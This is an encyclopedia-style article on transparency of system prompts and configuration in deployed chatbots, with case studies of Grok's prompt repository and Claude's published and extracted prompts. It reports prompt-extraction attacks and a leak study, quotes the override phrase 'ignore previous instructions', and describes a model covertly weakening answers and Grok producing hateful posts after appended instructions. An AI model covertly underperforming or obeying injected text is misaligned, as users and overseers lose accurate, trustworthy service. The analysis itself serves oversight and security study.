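# Source-code and configuration transparency for deployed AI systems

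## What makes up a deployed AI service and who can look inside

Source-code and configuration transparency means letting people outside a company see what its AI service runs on: the program code, the instructions the model receives before the user's message, the settings, and which model answers. It is part of algorithmic transparency, the wider principle that people who use, regulate or are affected by an automated decision should be able to see the factors behind it. That principle dates from the 1970s, when lenders began to score consumers by computer. A chatbot is harder to inspect than a credit score because its parts often come from several companies and its users normally see only the text box.

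An AI model is distinct from the system around it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that the boundary was often vague. They propose defining a model as its architecture (the layout of the network) and its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and a system as the model plus everything else, including the interface. The distinction can matter in court. Chinese judges convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material, and faulted them rather than the underlying model because the parts they had built around the model had drawn the material out of it.

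### From the device to the answer

Suppose a student opens the Claude app, picks the model Claude Fable 5.2, attaches a PDF and asks for help with a toxicology assignment. The app is the client, the part of the service that runs on the user's own machine. Everything else runs on servers, and the client is the only part a user can inspect without the company's help.

The servers first select which model will answer, a step called routing. In August 2025 OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* described a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and phrases such as "think hard about this". By late 2026 paying ChatGPT users mostly choose for themselves, within limits set out in OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Free users get GPT-5.6 Luna. A subscriber on the $200 plan who uses up the week's allowance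 of GPT-6 Pro moves automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT can still switch models automatically for safety. When the company began testing safety routing in September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reposted by Willison (2025) that it works message by message, so a conversation can change models midway and then change back.

Even an accurate model name doesn't fully specify how a request is handled. Schmalbach (2026) points out in *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* that two requests under the same name can go to different versions, get different amounts of computation, or run in different regions, and that the system may search the web before answering one but not the other.

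Next, the servers assemble the text that the model will read. This text begins with the system prompt, which the developer or the deploying company writes to shape the model's behaviour throughout the conversation. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes an order of authority in which the system prompt outranks the user's message, and the user's message outranks tool outputs. If the system prompt forbids copyrighted content, the model should refuse a user who asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi. If a web page retrieved by a tool contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the model should not follow them. Most companies keep their system prompts secret and tell the model not to reveal them. Some of the hidden text concerns the company's own reputation, as in the case reported in *WhatsApp's Hidden AI Instructions Told Chatbot Not to Mention Privacy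 Complaints* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

The system adds the student's PDF to this text, along with any stored memory of earlier conversations and any documents fetched by a retrieval component. While composing its answer, the model may also call tools, for instance to search the web or run a program. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) says one reason for using tools is that models cannot reliably do precise computation, so the system hands that work to software that can. The weights, which are billions of learned numbers, are used only when the model computes its answer from the assembled text.

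Safety filters check what goes into and comes out of the model. Many are classifiers, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes as smaller AI systems that detect requests in a guarded area or harmful output. The student has a fair chance of triggering one, since Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists toxicology among the guarded topics. The filters check everything the model reads, including memory, search results and files, so a passage deep in the PDF can trigger them even if the question is harmless. The blocked request then goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, and the app shows a notice and labels the answer with that model's name. If the student's university had sent the same request through the API (the interface through which other programs call the model), the request would have stopped there unless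 the university had set up a switch to another model.

Server-side switches, which are settings on the company's machines that change what the service does without a new release, are the hardest part to notice. Anthropic updated its biology filter on 6 August 2026 in its own apps and on its own platform, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow. For a while, the same model therefore had different filters depending on where customers used it. ChatGPT users who had selected "Latest" in the model menu switched to GPT-6 automatically.

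Several companies may each control part of this path. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot for which one firm provides the model, another hosts it, and a third adds the filters and company-specific knowledge. Even a firm that wanted to publish everything might have only its own part.

### Model, system and surface

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes a company can make after launch into three layers. The model layer holds the weights, which a company can change by further training, distillation (training one model to imitate another) or quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save computation). The system layer holds system prompts, classifiers, retrieval, tool access, routing rules and the compute budget for each answer. The surface layer is where people interact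 with the service, and it covers differences between the chatbot and the API and switching models mid-conversation. The client also fits best in this layer.

Abraham and Bucknall object that legal duties apply mainly to the model layer, while many changes happen in the other two layers. They use the term "silent update" for a change that materially affects what users get but that the company does not publicly disclose, and such a change can leave the weights unaltered.

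In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, complained of worse answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three changes, all outside the model's weights. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, roughly how long the model thinks, from high to medium. On 26 March, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug caused the software to keep clearing it every turn, which made the model seem forgetful. On 16 April, the company added a line to the system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Developers who called the same models through the API were unaffected. Anthropic had explained the first change in a dialog inside the product, but it could not tell users about the bug because it had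 not yet discovered it.

### Why reading the code goes only so far

In ordinary software, the code specifies the behaviour. If a program rejects every loan applicant with an income below some figure, a patient reader can find that figure in the code. Much of the system layer can be read in the same way, because routing rules, tool definitions and prompt templates are either code or plain text. Readers can learn a good deal from them when they are published.

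The model differs from ordinary software because the code that trains and runs it does not show how it will behave. Julio's *Demystifying AI* describes a program of about 200 lines, published by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in February 2026, that trains and runs a small GPT-type language model with no outside libraries. Given different training text, the same program produces a model that writes different things. Willison's *nanochat* describes a larger Karpathy project, which builds a whole ChatGPT-style service in about 8,000 lines. Four hours of training on rented machines, costing about $100, produce a model that can just about hold a conversation, while twelve hours produce one that slightly outperforms GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Someone who knew every line of the program could not tell from the code which of the two models was running. Classifiers are also learned models, so the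 code may show that a filter exists and when it runs, but not what it will block.

Until recently it was more or less impossible to understand a model by reading its weights, but it is now possible in some cases. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 1,461 problems in which it had to build, modify or analyse small networks by working directly on their weights, without any training. Astra solved 83% of them, including all 448 in which the weights alone determined the right answer. Of the 243 failures, 241 involved networks that had learned their weights from data, and most of these depended on how the network would behave on real data that Astra did not have, a limitation that also applies to anyone who inspects a commercial model.

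*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes a network that plays the video game Breakout. Astra wrote it by setting the weights directly and used only 4% of them. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, translated the network back into code that matched it in every game state. By contrast, a network trained on the game in the usual way uses nearly all its weights, most of them very small, and has no tidy program behind it to recover. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) found that, with trained image classifiers, Claude Opus 5.5 did well at the outer layers but made unreliable claims about what happened between them. All of these networks are tiny compared with the models companies deploy.

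### Who might look, and at what

Black-box access lets someone only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access lets them inspect the weights and internal computation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds a category called outside-the-box access, which covers source code, documentation, logs, training data and the company's internal records. This kind of access is independent of how much access someone has to the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it, but may know nothing about the system prompt and filters that a company adds when deploying it. A court expert with a full set of internal documents may never have had access to the model itself.

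Papers also describe "grey-box" access, but they use the term differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to the rest of the service, including the logs, the prompts in force and the tool records, but not the model's weights. A business that deploys another company's model typically has this second kind of access. The term is therefore unclear unless the writer specifies what the viewer could see.

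| Viewer | Usual access | What can widen it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Black-box, plus the client and whatever the company publishes | A leak, or getting the model to reveal its prompt |
| Independent researcher | The same, often through the API and under terms that restrict benchmarking | An open release of code or weights |
| Contracted evaluator | Often black-box | The developer's consent |
| Regulator | Black-box, until the company cooperates | A legal power to demand documents |
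| Court | None, until someone brings a case | An order to hand over documents or code |

How much an auditor can establish from black-box access alone is a matter of dispute.

Companies defend secrecy by citing competition, security and privacy. A system prompt can contain methods that a firm considers its own, and rivals can use a model's reasoning to train a competing model. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract that reasoning without passing the request to another model. Neumann and colleagues list security reasons that include preventing prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the model will read, and the concern that users who know how a safeguard works will get around it. Privacy is a concern because logs, memory and retrieved documents contain what users and customers have written.

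### Shown, checked, understood

A company can disclose a practice publicly without users being able to tell when it affects them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its 319-page system card, a safety document, included a paragraph about requests for help with cutting-edge AI development. The model would deliberately weaken its answers to these requests without telling users, who could not have known from the answers themselves. Anthropic said this affected roughly 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers protested within hours, and that Anthropic apologised and decided to make the restriction visible.

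The system a company describes may also differ from the one it runs. An API response usually includes a model name, but the provider fills in that field, and Abraham and Bucknall found no public mechanism at any of nine providers for verifying that the weights, prompt and filters in use match those described in the safety report. Turley promised that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, but that answer comes from the system the user wants to check.

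A viewer who has the actual code or configuration may still not understand its effects. The 25-word cap in Claude Code's system prompt was two short sentences of plain English. Anthropic had the text, the weights and several weeks of internal tests, and saw no harm in the change. Its engineers found the harm only later, when they removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance from the cap. An outsider reading the same two sentences would probably not have noticed a problem.

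Publishing a system's prompt or program might give users a reason to doubt it, or might reassure people who can neither check nor understand what was published. Over-trust is believing a system to be more reliable than it is. Over-reliance is accepting its output when that output is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats over-reliance strictly as an observable behaviour, distinct from the attitude of trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "under-reliance" for the opposite error of rejecting correct advice.

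## Grok's published instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began publishing the system prompts of its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after two changes to those prompts had embarrassed it within three months. A third and worse incident followed in July, and this time outsiders had a public record to read. Grok has its own website and apps, and it also runs as a bot on X, Musk's social network, where people tag @grok in a post and get a public reply.

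### How the prompts became public

In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and asked to see its reasoning. Its response cited an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", which it had in fact been given. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee who had come from OpenAI added the instruction without asking anyone. He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change once people pointed it out, and wrote, "If you ask me, the system is working as it should."

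At that point xAI did not post its prompts anywhere, but it let Grok repeat them to people who asked. In a post he later deleted, Babuschkin wrote that users "should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do". The advantage over a published file was that the text came from the running chatbot, but a model can misquote its prompt or make parts of it up.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X. The bot began to bring up "white genocide", the unfounded claim that white South African farmers are victims of an organised killing campaign. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a user who asked whether a baseball pitcher's reported pay was accurate and got a reply about farm attacks that didn't mention baseball.

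xAI called the change unauthorised and made three promises in a statement that VentureBeat printed in full. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, since someone had got around the existing review. And it would set up a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that its automated systems missed.

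xAI did not publish the offending instruction. Grok told users that it had orders to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real", but *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, which repeats this wording, warns that a chatbot is not a reliable source about itself. The new files on GitHub didn't settle what the instruction was either. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* describes them as mostly technical instructions with no evidence of political influence. This is to be expected, because xAI had already restored the earlier prompt, so the public history began just after the change that led xAI to publish it.

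Many people saw the publication as damage control. In a Hacker News discussion copied on the site frontpage, one commenter imagined xAI telling its staff to "sanitize the instructions" and post something that need not match what was running. Another objected that nothing proved these were the only prompts in use. Others recalled that X had released its recommendation code in the name of transparency and then not updated it for nearly two years. One commenter called the release a "very good move" and hoped other companies would copy it. The timing does suggest damage control, since xAI announced the release in its statement about the scandal and said it hoped to strengthen trust in Grok. Babuschkin had defended open prompts three months earlier, but he was also responding to a scandal then.

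Tests in April had already given some reason to think that the prompt was not the only influence on Grok's answers. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation in these tests, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggested that the company might also be steering Grok by further training or by adjusting its output probabilities. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to disclose such controls as well.

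### July 2025

A GitHub repository is a project folder that records each change, or commit, with its date and the lines removed and added. Anyone could therefore use xAI's repository, grok-prompts, to follow the company's edits during a very bad week for Grok. Neumann and colleagues traced the commits that changed the prompt for the "Ask Grok" function on 9, 12 and 15 July.

| July 2025 | Published prompts | Events |
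|---|---|---|
| 4–7 | xAI tells Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they are well substantiated | Musk announces a "significantly" improved Grok; users complain of a tilt to the right |
| 7–8 | No trace of the instructions that xAI later blamed | Grok praises Hitler; xAI switches off the X bot |
| 9 | xAI deletes the "politically incorrect" line | xAI launches a new model, Grok 4 |
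| 12 | xAI adds a new line allowing "politically incorrect" answers | xAI has apologised the night before |
| 15 | xAI deletes a line ending "You're okay with vulgarity" and asks for "independent analysis" instead of the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI | xAI explains why Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions |

The published record of Grok's instructions was useful almost at once. On the morning of 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that Grok had told a user that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental". Lucas Hansen, a programmer who cofounded the nonprofit CivAI, attributed the shift to the new prompt. He could compare it with the wording from two months earlier, which had only warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. He judged the new version more aggressive.

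Later that day people were sharing far worse posts by Grok. It had written that people with surnames like "Steinberg" kept turning up in "anti-white" activism, named Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with the problem, and called itself "MechaHitler". On 10 July the programmer and blogger Simon Willison offered his "best guess" that the two lines from the holiday weekend had caused these posts. The guess was sensible because the lines were new, they encouraged political incorrectness, and xAI had just deleted one of them.

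xAI gave a different explanation. Its statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) dates to late on Friday 11 July, traced the problem to code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that runs before the model gets its input. The page *Groks instructies* has a copy of the whole text. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to this code had begun to append eleven outdated instructions to what Grok read. xAI's engineers then removed parts of the prompt to find the cause, as Anthropic's later did with Claude Code, and singled out three. One read "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told Grok to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a thread full of hate speech, xAI concluded, these lines led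 Grok to join in.

Willison searched the repository for the line about offending people and reports, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, that it appears nowhere in the history of the published prompts. Someone who read the repository carefully on 8 July would have found two provocative lines and blamed them, but could not have known about the three that xAI held responsible. Another of the eleven lines, about not blindly deferring to "mainstream authority or media", closely resembles the prompt that xAI had published in May, so the appended block was probably an old draft of that prompt left in the code. xAI allowed "politically incorrect" answers again on 12 July, three days after removing the earlier line, which also fits its view that this line had not been the main cause.

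The programmer Ian Bicking, in a comment that Willison added, doubted that a prompt could explain so much, since small prompt edits do not push other companies' models into racism. Even if the edit did trigger the behaviour, he argued, that indicated looser safety work at xAI. Musk partly agreed. In a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), he said he had spent hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". xAI's statement, by contrast, had described the root cause as independent of the underlying model. These accounts are compatible if the appended text triggered the behaviour and training had left the model susceptible to it, but a repository of prompts could have revealed only the text.

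The episode also reflected badly on the other two promises from May. Extra review of prompt edits did not stop a change that arrived through other code, and the faulty update ran for 16 hours despite the round-the-clock team. xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and turned the bot off at 3:13 p.m.

### What outsiders could do with the history

*The New York Times* used the repository to test how Grok's answers changed with its system prompt. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters ran Grok through the API with the prompts xAI had used at various dates and asked each version the same 41 political questions, which came from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics"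 under the 16 May prompt but named the left under the 6 July prompt. Between those dates, Musk publicly promised to fix Grok after a user complained about its answer that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier.

FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the *Times* as finding that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. The reporters also tried a version for businesses that runs without these editorial instructions, and its answers were much more neutral. That comparison is good evidence that the published lines had an effect, and it would have been harder to make without dated copies of the old prompts. But it covers only the prompts that xAI published.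 A rerun of the prompt published for 8 July would have left out the eleven appended instructions, so its answers might have been much milder than those Grok gave on X that day.

The prompts could also help rule out an explanation for Grok's behaviour. After Grok 4's release, users noticed that it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. When asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, it searched for Musk's posts on the conflict. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) notes that the system prompt contained no instruction to do this. Willison suspected that the model identified xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and so took his opinions as a guide. xAI later gave much the same explanation. On 13 July it added a developer comment to the prompt, conceding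 that this behaviour was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and saying that a fix to the model itself was on the way. It added the line about "independent analysis" two days later.

The repository cannot show that the published prompt is the one in use. Its history records what xAI posted and when, but xAI's servers can add to that text or replace it before the model reads it. Willison proposed that the repository should update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt, and called the company's manual process "clearly not adequate for the job". Automatic updates would keep xAI from forgetting to post a new prompt, but they might still have missed the July instructions if the code appended them after loading the published file. To rule that out, xAI would have to publish the full text the model receives, and users would still have to trust that the text was complete.

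Users can try to check the published file by getting the chatbot to repeat its prompt and comparing the two, but this doesn't always work. In the same week, a subscriber to Grok 4 Heavy, which then cost $300 a month, could not get it to show its prompt and got a reply that it had been instructed not to. Willison first reported this as a retreat from openness. He then added that it might be a display bug, because the app seemed to mishandle some formatting tags in the prompt. Later he wrote that Heavy might have run a search and found the ordinary Grok 4's prompt, and he concluded that it was impossible to tell.

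### The repository since then

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed the contents of the repository in November 2025. The repository had prompts for Grok 4 on the website and on X, for Grok 3, for the X bot, and for a feature that explains posts, as well as the short text that xAI puts before API requests. The licence lets anyone reuse the files as long as they share their own versions on the same terms. The institute credited xAI with regular releases. Of the other companies it compared, only Anthropic published any prompts.

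The list omits Grok's personas, which are characters with their own instructions. Those instructions became public through a leak on Grok's website. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* found instructions for a therapist, a doctor, a romantic anime character named Ani, and a conspiracy theorist whose job was to convince users that "a secret global cabal" runs the world. These instructions would probably interest the public more than most of what xAI chose to publish.

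xAI also stopped updating grok-prompts. In late October 2025, xAI's GitHub page listed the repository's last change as 2 September. In August 2026, it listed the last change as 18 November 2025, although xAI had updated other repositories that month. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an automated profile of the project, still described it as "actively updated", while the profile's activity check rated it "Inactive". The public continued to submit comments and proposed edits, and the number of open issues rose from 46 in late October 2025 to 66 in August 2026.

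xAI has kept releasing models in the meantime. AI Toolbox's *Best Grok Prompts 2026* (2026) dates Grok 4.6 to 12 August 2026, almost nine months after the last published change. It is conceivable that the new models run on the old prompts, but *System Prompts Leaks*, an outside collection, has separate prompts for Grok 4.2, with several personalities. xAI did open the code of its coding agent, Grok Build, in 2026, in a different repository. For the chatbot that most people use, its promise to let the public review every prompt change seems to have lapsed without an announcement.

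## Claude's system prompts, published and extracted

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its Claude chat apps in August 2024, nine months before xAI did the same for Grok. Unlike xAI, it has continued to publish them, and it posted the prompt for Claude Fable 5.2 on the day it released the model in November 2026. Outsiders have also extracted much longer texts from Claude, so readers can compare the published prompts with what the model seems to receive.

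### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic's *System Prompts* has dated entries, going back to July 2024, for the prompts used on the claude.ai website and in the mobile apps. These prompts do not apply to the API, where customers write their own. Anthropic does not publish the prompts for Claude Code or for Cowork, its agent for office work.

The dates can help a user work out why Claude has changed. In November 2025, Anthropic added a passage to Claude's system prompts saying that Claude need not apologise to people who insult it. Willison (2025) noted that the passage came with Opus 4.5, and that Anthropic had added it to the prompts of two older models on 19 November, a few days before Opus 4.5 came out. A user who found the older models less apologetic that week could have looked up the reason.

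Models since the Claude 4.6 generation of February 2026 have only one entry each. Anthropic says this is because each model name now refers to a single fixed snapshot. But a company can edit a model's prompt without changing the model, so a single entry could mean either that Anthropic doesn't change the prompt until the next model or that it no longer lists the changes it makes before then.

Willison turned the entries into a GitHub history that shows which words changed between versions. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compares the prompts for Fable 5, released in June 2026, and Fable 5.1, released in September. The new prompt had a long section against reproducing song lyrics. Days earlier, news had broken that two music publishers were suing Anthropic for training on lyrics, and Willison doubted that this was a coincidence. The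 section also rules out drawing well-known characters. In its worked example, a parent wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude recognises Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison tried the same request, Claude repeated the example's answer almost word for word. This is decent evidence that the published text was in use, which nobody could establish for Grok's prompts by reading xAI's repository.

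Some of the published instructions concern Anthropic's own affairs. In June 2026 the company suspended Fable 5 for more than two weeks to comply with US export controls. In a prompt Willison quoted that August, Anthropic tells Claude to confirm the suspension if asked and not to give its own opinion of the controls.

### What it leaves out

The published prompts omit the descriptions of Claude's tools, which explain what each tool does and how to call it. In *system-prompts*, Willison (2026) calls these descriptions arguably more important than the prompt itself for anyone who wants to get the most out of the app. He asked Claude for them in April 2026 and got a list of 23 tools, including ones for searching past chats, running commands and looking up sports results.

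Anthropic also leaves out blocks of instructions that it adds when a particular feature is on, which can mislead even a careful reader. The Fable 5 prompt allowed Claude to end a conversation with an abusive user after a single warning. The published Fable 5.1 prompt doesn't mention ending conversations, so a reader comparing the two would conclude that Anthropic had dropped the rule. But when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the model said that the rule was still in force and now called for several attempts to redirect the conversation before the warning. It said that this rule came from a separate block that Anthropic does not publish. A model can be wrong about its own instructions, though here it described a tool that isn't mentioned in the published prompt.

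The same doubt applies to other deletions. Fable 5.1's published prompt omits an earlier instruction to avoid encouraging dependence, for instance by thanking people for reaching out or inviting them to keep talking. Anthropic may have decided the model no longer needs this rule, or it may have moved it somewhere readers can't see.

Most companies publish less than Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's comparison listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba as publishing no system prompts. By April 2026 Willison was calling Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat products, which fits with xAI having neglected its repository by then. OpenAI and the French company Mistral do release the code of their coding tools, including the prompts, so anyone can read OpenAI's instructions for Codex but not for ChatGPT.

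### How much of the text is public

A few hours after Fable 5.2's release, a hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator posted what he described as its full prompt. According to *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, his file had 953,659 characters, while Anthropic's published prompt had 31,881. On those figures, Anthropic had published about 3% of the text.

However, the two texts probably belong to different products. The article names Claude Code as the source, but much of what it describes would be odd in a coding tool, including guides to booking a restaurant by phone, claiming expenses and renewing a prescription from a photo of the bottle. The file is also far too long to fit what Anthropic has said about Claude Code. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes an Anthropic engineer as saying that the new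 class of models "want a smaller system prompt". A likelier source is the desktop app or Cowork, since the file also has rules for handling files on the user's computer. If so, the 3% figure compares the core instructions of a chat app with nearly everything a different, more powerful product gives the model.

The comparison is fairer for Fable 5.1. 凤凰网's *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026) reports about 27,000 characters in the published prompt and about 275,000 in Pliny's file. That file covers memory, web search, copyright, connected apps and 46 tools, roughly what one would expect from the chat app.

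| Model and text compared | Published characters | Extracted characters | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, whole file | about 27,000 | about 275,000 | 10% |
| Fable 5.2, whole file | 31,881 | 953,659 | 3% |
| Fable 5.2, without tools and guides | 31,881 | about 196,000 | 16% |

The last row excludes about 330,000 characters defining 128 tools and about 428,000 characters in 44 guides to particular jobs. The remaining text covers behaviour, memory and safety, so it is the part most like the published prompt.

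Length is a poor measure of what readers are missing, though. In the Fable 5.2 file, the description of one tool for building web pages takes up 37,794 characters, more than the whole published prompt, and few users would miss it. Other passages are short but matter to everyone, including three rules that 凤凰网 describes. Claude must not store salaries, diagnoses or identity numbers in its long-term memory. It must refuse to trade shares, transfer money or type in a real password, even if the user authorises it. Those two rules would reassure most people, but the third might not. Claude must not say "according to my memory" when it draws on its memory, in case the user feels watched.

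### The security case for secrecy

Companies argue that someone who reads a system prompt can use it to attack the service. *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt Leak*, an article by the security vendor Penligent, says an attacker might learn which tools the model has, when it calls them, what triggers the safeguards, and which outside services it connects to. An attacker who learns that an agent can send email, for example, will look for a way to misuse that. Penligent compares such knowledge to knowing which database a website runs on, which shortens the search for a weakness but is not itself a weakness.

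Nearly everything on that list comes from tool descriptions and routing rules, which Anthropic does not publish. A rule about song lyrics would probably not help an attacker. The security argument therefore supports keeping only some of the text private, and it applies to that part only if the text stays hidden.

The evidence suggests that telling a model to keep its system prompt secret usually doesn't work. In a study called Nevan, published as *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) tested 363 models available through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. Every model received the same short system prompt, which contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to persuade the model to reveal the code. An attempt succeeded only if the exact code appeared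 in a reply, so nobody had to judge whether a partial leak counted.

Of the 363 models, 296 revealed the code, 50 did not, and 17 were unusable, for example because they produced only audio. The 296 were 82% of all the models and 86% of the usable ones. They included three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, which were old by then but still available.

The rate of four in five is the share of models that leaked at least once, not how often any one model leaks. The models that never leaked resisted only what the researchers tried. A little-used role-playing model counts as much as a famous one. The code was meaningless, and a model might guard something it recognised as a password more closely. A real product might also have a filter that blocks replies containing its prompt.

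Serpa and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that 92% of 14,904 custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions, were vulnerable to prompt extraction. They also mention GitHub collections with the prompts of more than 30 commercial products. Pliny needed only hours to extract each of the system prompts for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

The standard advice to developers assumes that system prompts leak. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, warns that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" and advises developers to keep passwords and access keys out of it and to enforce limits outside the model. If a separate program checks whether a user may delete an account, an attacker who has read the whole prompt still can't delete one. Fable's biology and cybersecurity filters work this way, as separate classifiers. Anthropic also seems to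 accept that prompts aren't secrets. According to Penligent, it does not count getting Claude to reveal its system prompt as a cybersecurity risk, and one reason it gives is that it publishes its prompts anyway.

Secrecy may still slow an attacker down, and for a small company with an obscure product that might be enough. But it mostly stops people who won't try to get around it, and the largest group of them is ordinary users.

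### The commercial case

A system prompt can also represent a lot of work that a rival could copy. After the Fable 5 prompt leaked in 2026, *The System Prompt Architecture Behind Anthropic's "Mythos" Tier*, a forum post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, recommended it to people building their own agents. The post praised its "incredible architectural learnings", especially on how Claude coordinates its tools. Enterprise DNA's *A repo claiming to be a leaked, cleaned-up "Claude Fable 5"* describes a GitHub project that repackaged the supposed prompt for use with Google's and OpenAI's models. The project received 330 stars, which are similar to bookmarks, in three days, although Enterprise DNA could not verify that the text was authentic.

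Copying a prompt may not do the original company much harm, because many of the instructions correct the habits of one particular model. In April 2026 Anthropic removed an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely" and "honestly" from the Opus prompt, and Willison presumed that the new model no longer overused them. By September it had put the instruction into the prompt for Fable 5.1. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) compared extracted copies and found that Anthropic had also replaced a near-ban on bullet points in reports with permission to use them where they help. He describes model quirks and product design as "moving targets". A rival that copied the June prompt would have had fixes for Fable 5's faults rather than its own model's, and by September those fixes would have been out of date for Claude too.

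Most of the value of copying a system prompt, like most of the security risk, seems to lie in the tool definitions. A company could keep those private and still publish its rules on how the model should treat people. Anthropic does roughly this, although it also withholds some of those rules, including the ones on memory and on ending conversations.

### An audit of 88 prompts

Leaked prompts also allow outsiders to check whether companies' instructions serve their users. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, audited the prompts of 88 commercial AI products. They put the number of instructions they reviewed at 3,249, though their results rest on 1,818 passages, most of them a single sentence. They judged each passage on eight dimensions:

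- openness about being an AI
- truthfulness
- privacy
- safe use of tools
- respect for the user's choices, without manipulation
- handling of unsafe requests
- prevention of harm
- fairness and neutrality

The auditors could rate a passage as protective or problematic on each dimension. "NEVER lie or make things up" is protective. Instructions never to admit to being an AI, or for a coding tool to assume that a command worked if the expected output doesn't appear, are problematic. The auditors ignored instructions that only make the product work.

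Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the labels, six trained annotators screened them, and three experts made the final decisions. A passage counted as problematic only if all three experts agreed, so a looser standard would have counted more. The experts set aside another 29 passages as borderline, including an instruction for a chatbot never to end a conversation or suggest ending it.

The audit found at least one protective instruction in 87 of the 88 products (98.9%), but only 21 (23.9%) had protective instructions on all eight dimensions. Fourteen of those 21 were general-purpose chatbots. Most products addressed truthfulness and user choice, but fewer addressed privacy and unsafe requests (about 60% each). Thirty-four products (38.6%) had at least one instruction that worked against users. The most common kind restricted users' choices, often by telling a coding tool or other agent to act without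 asking first.

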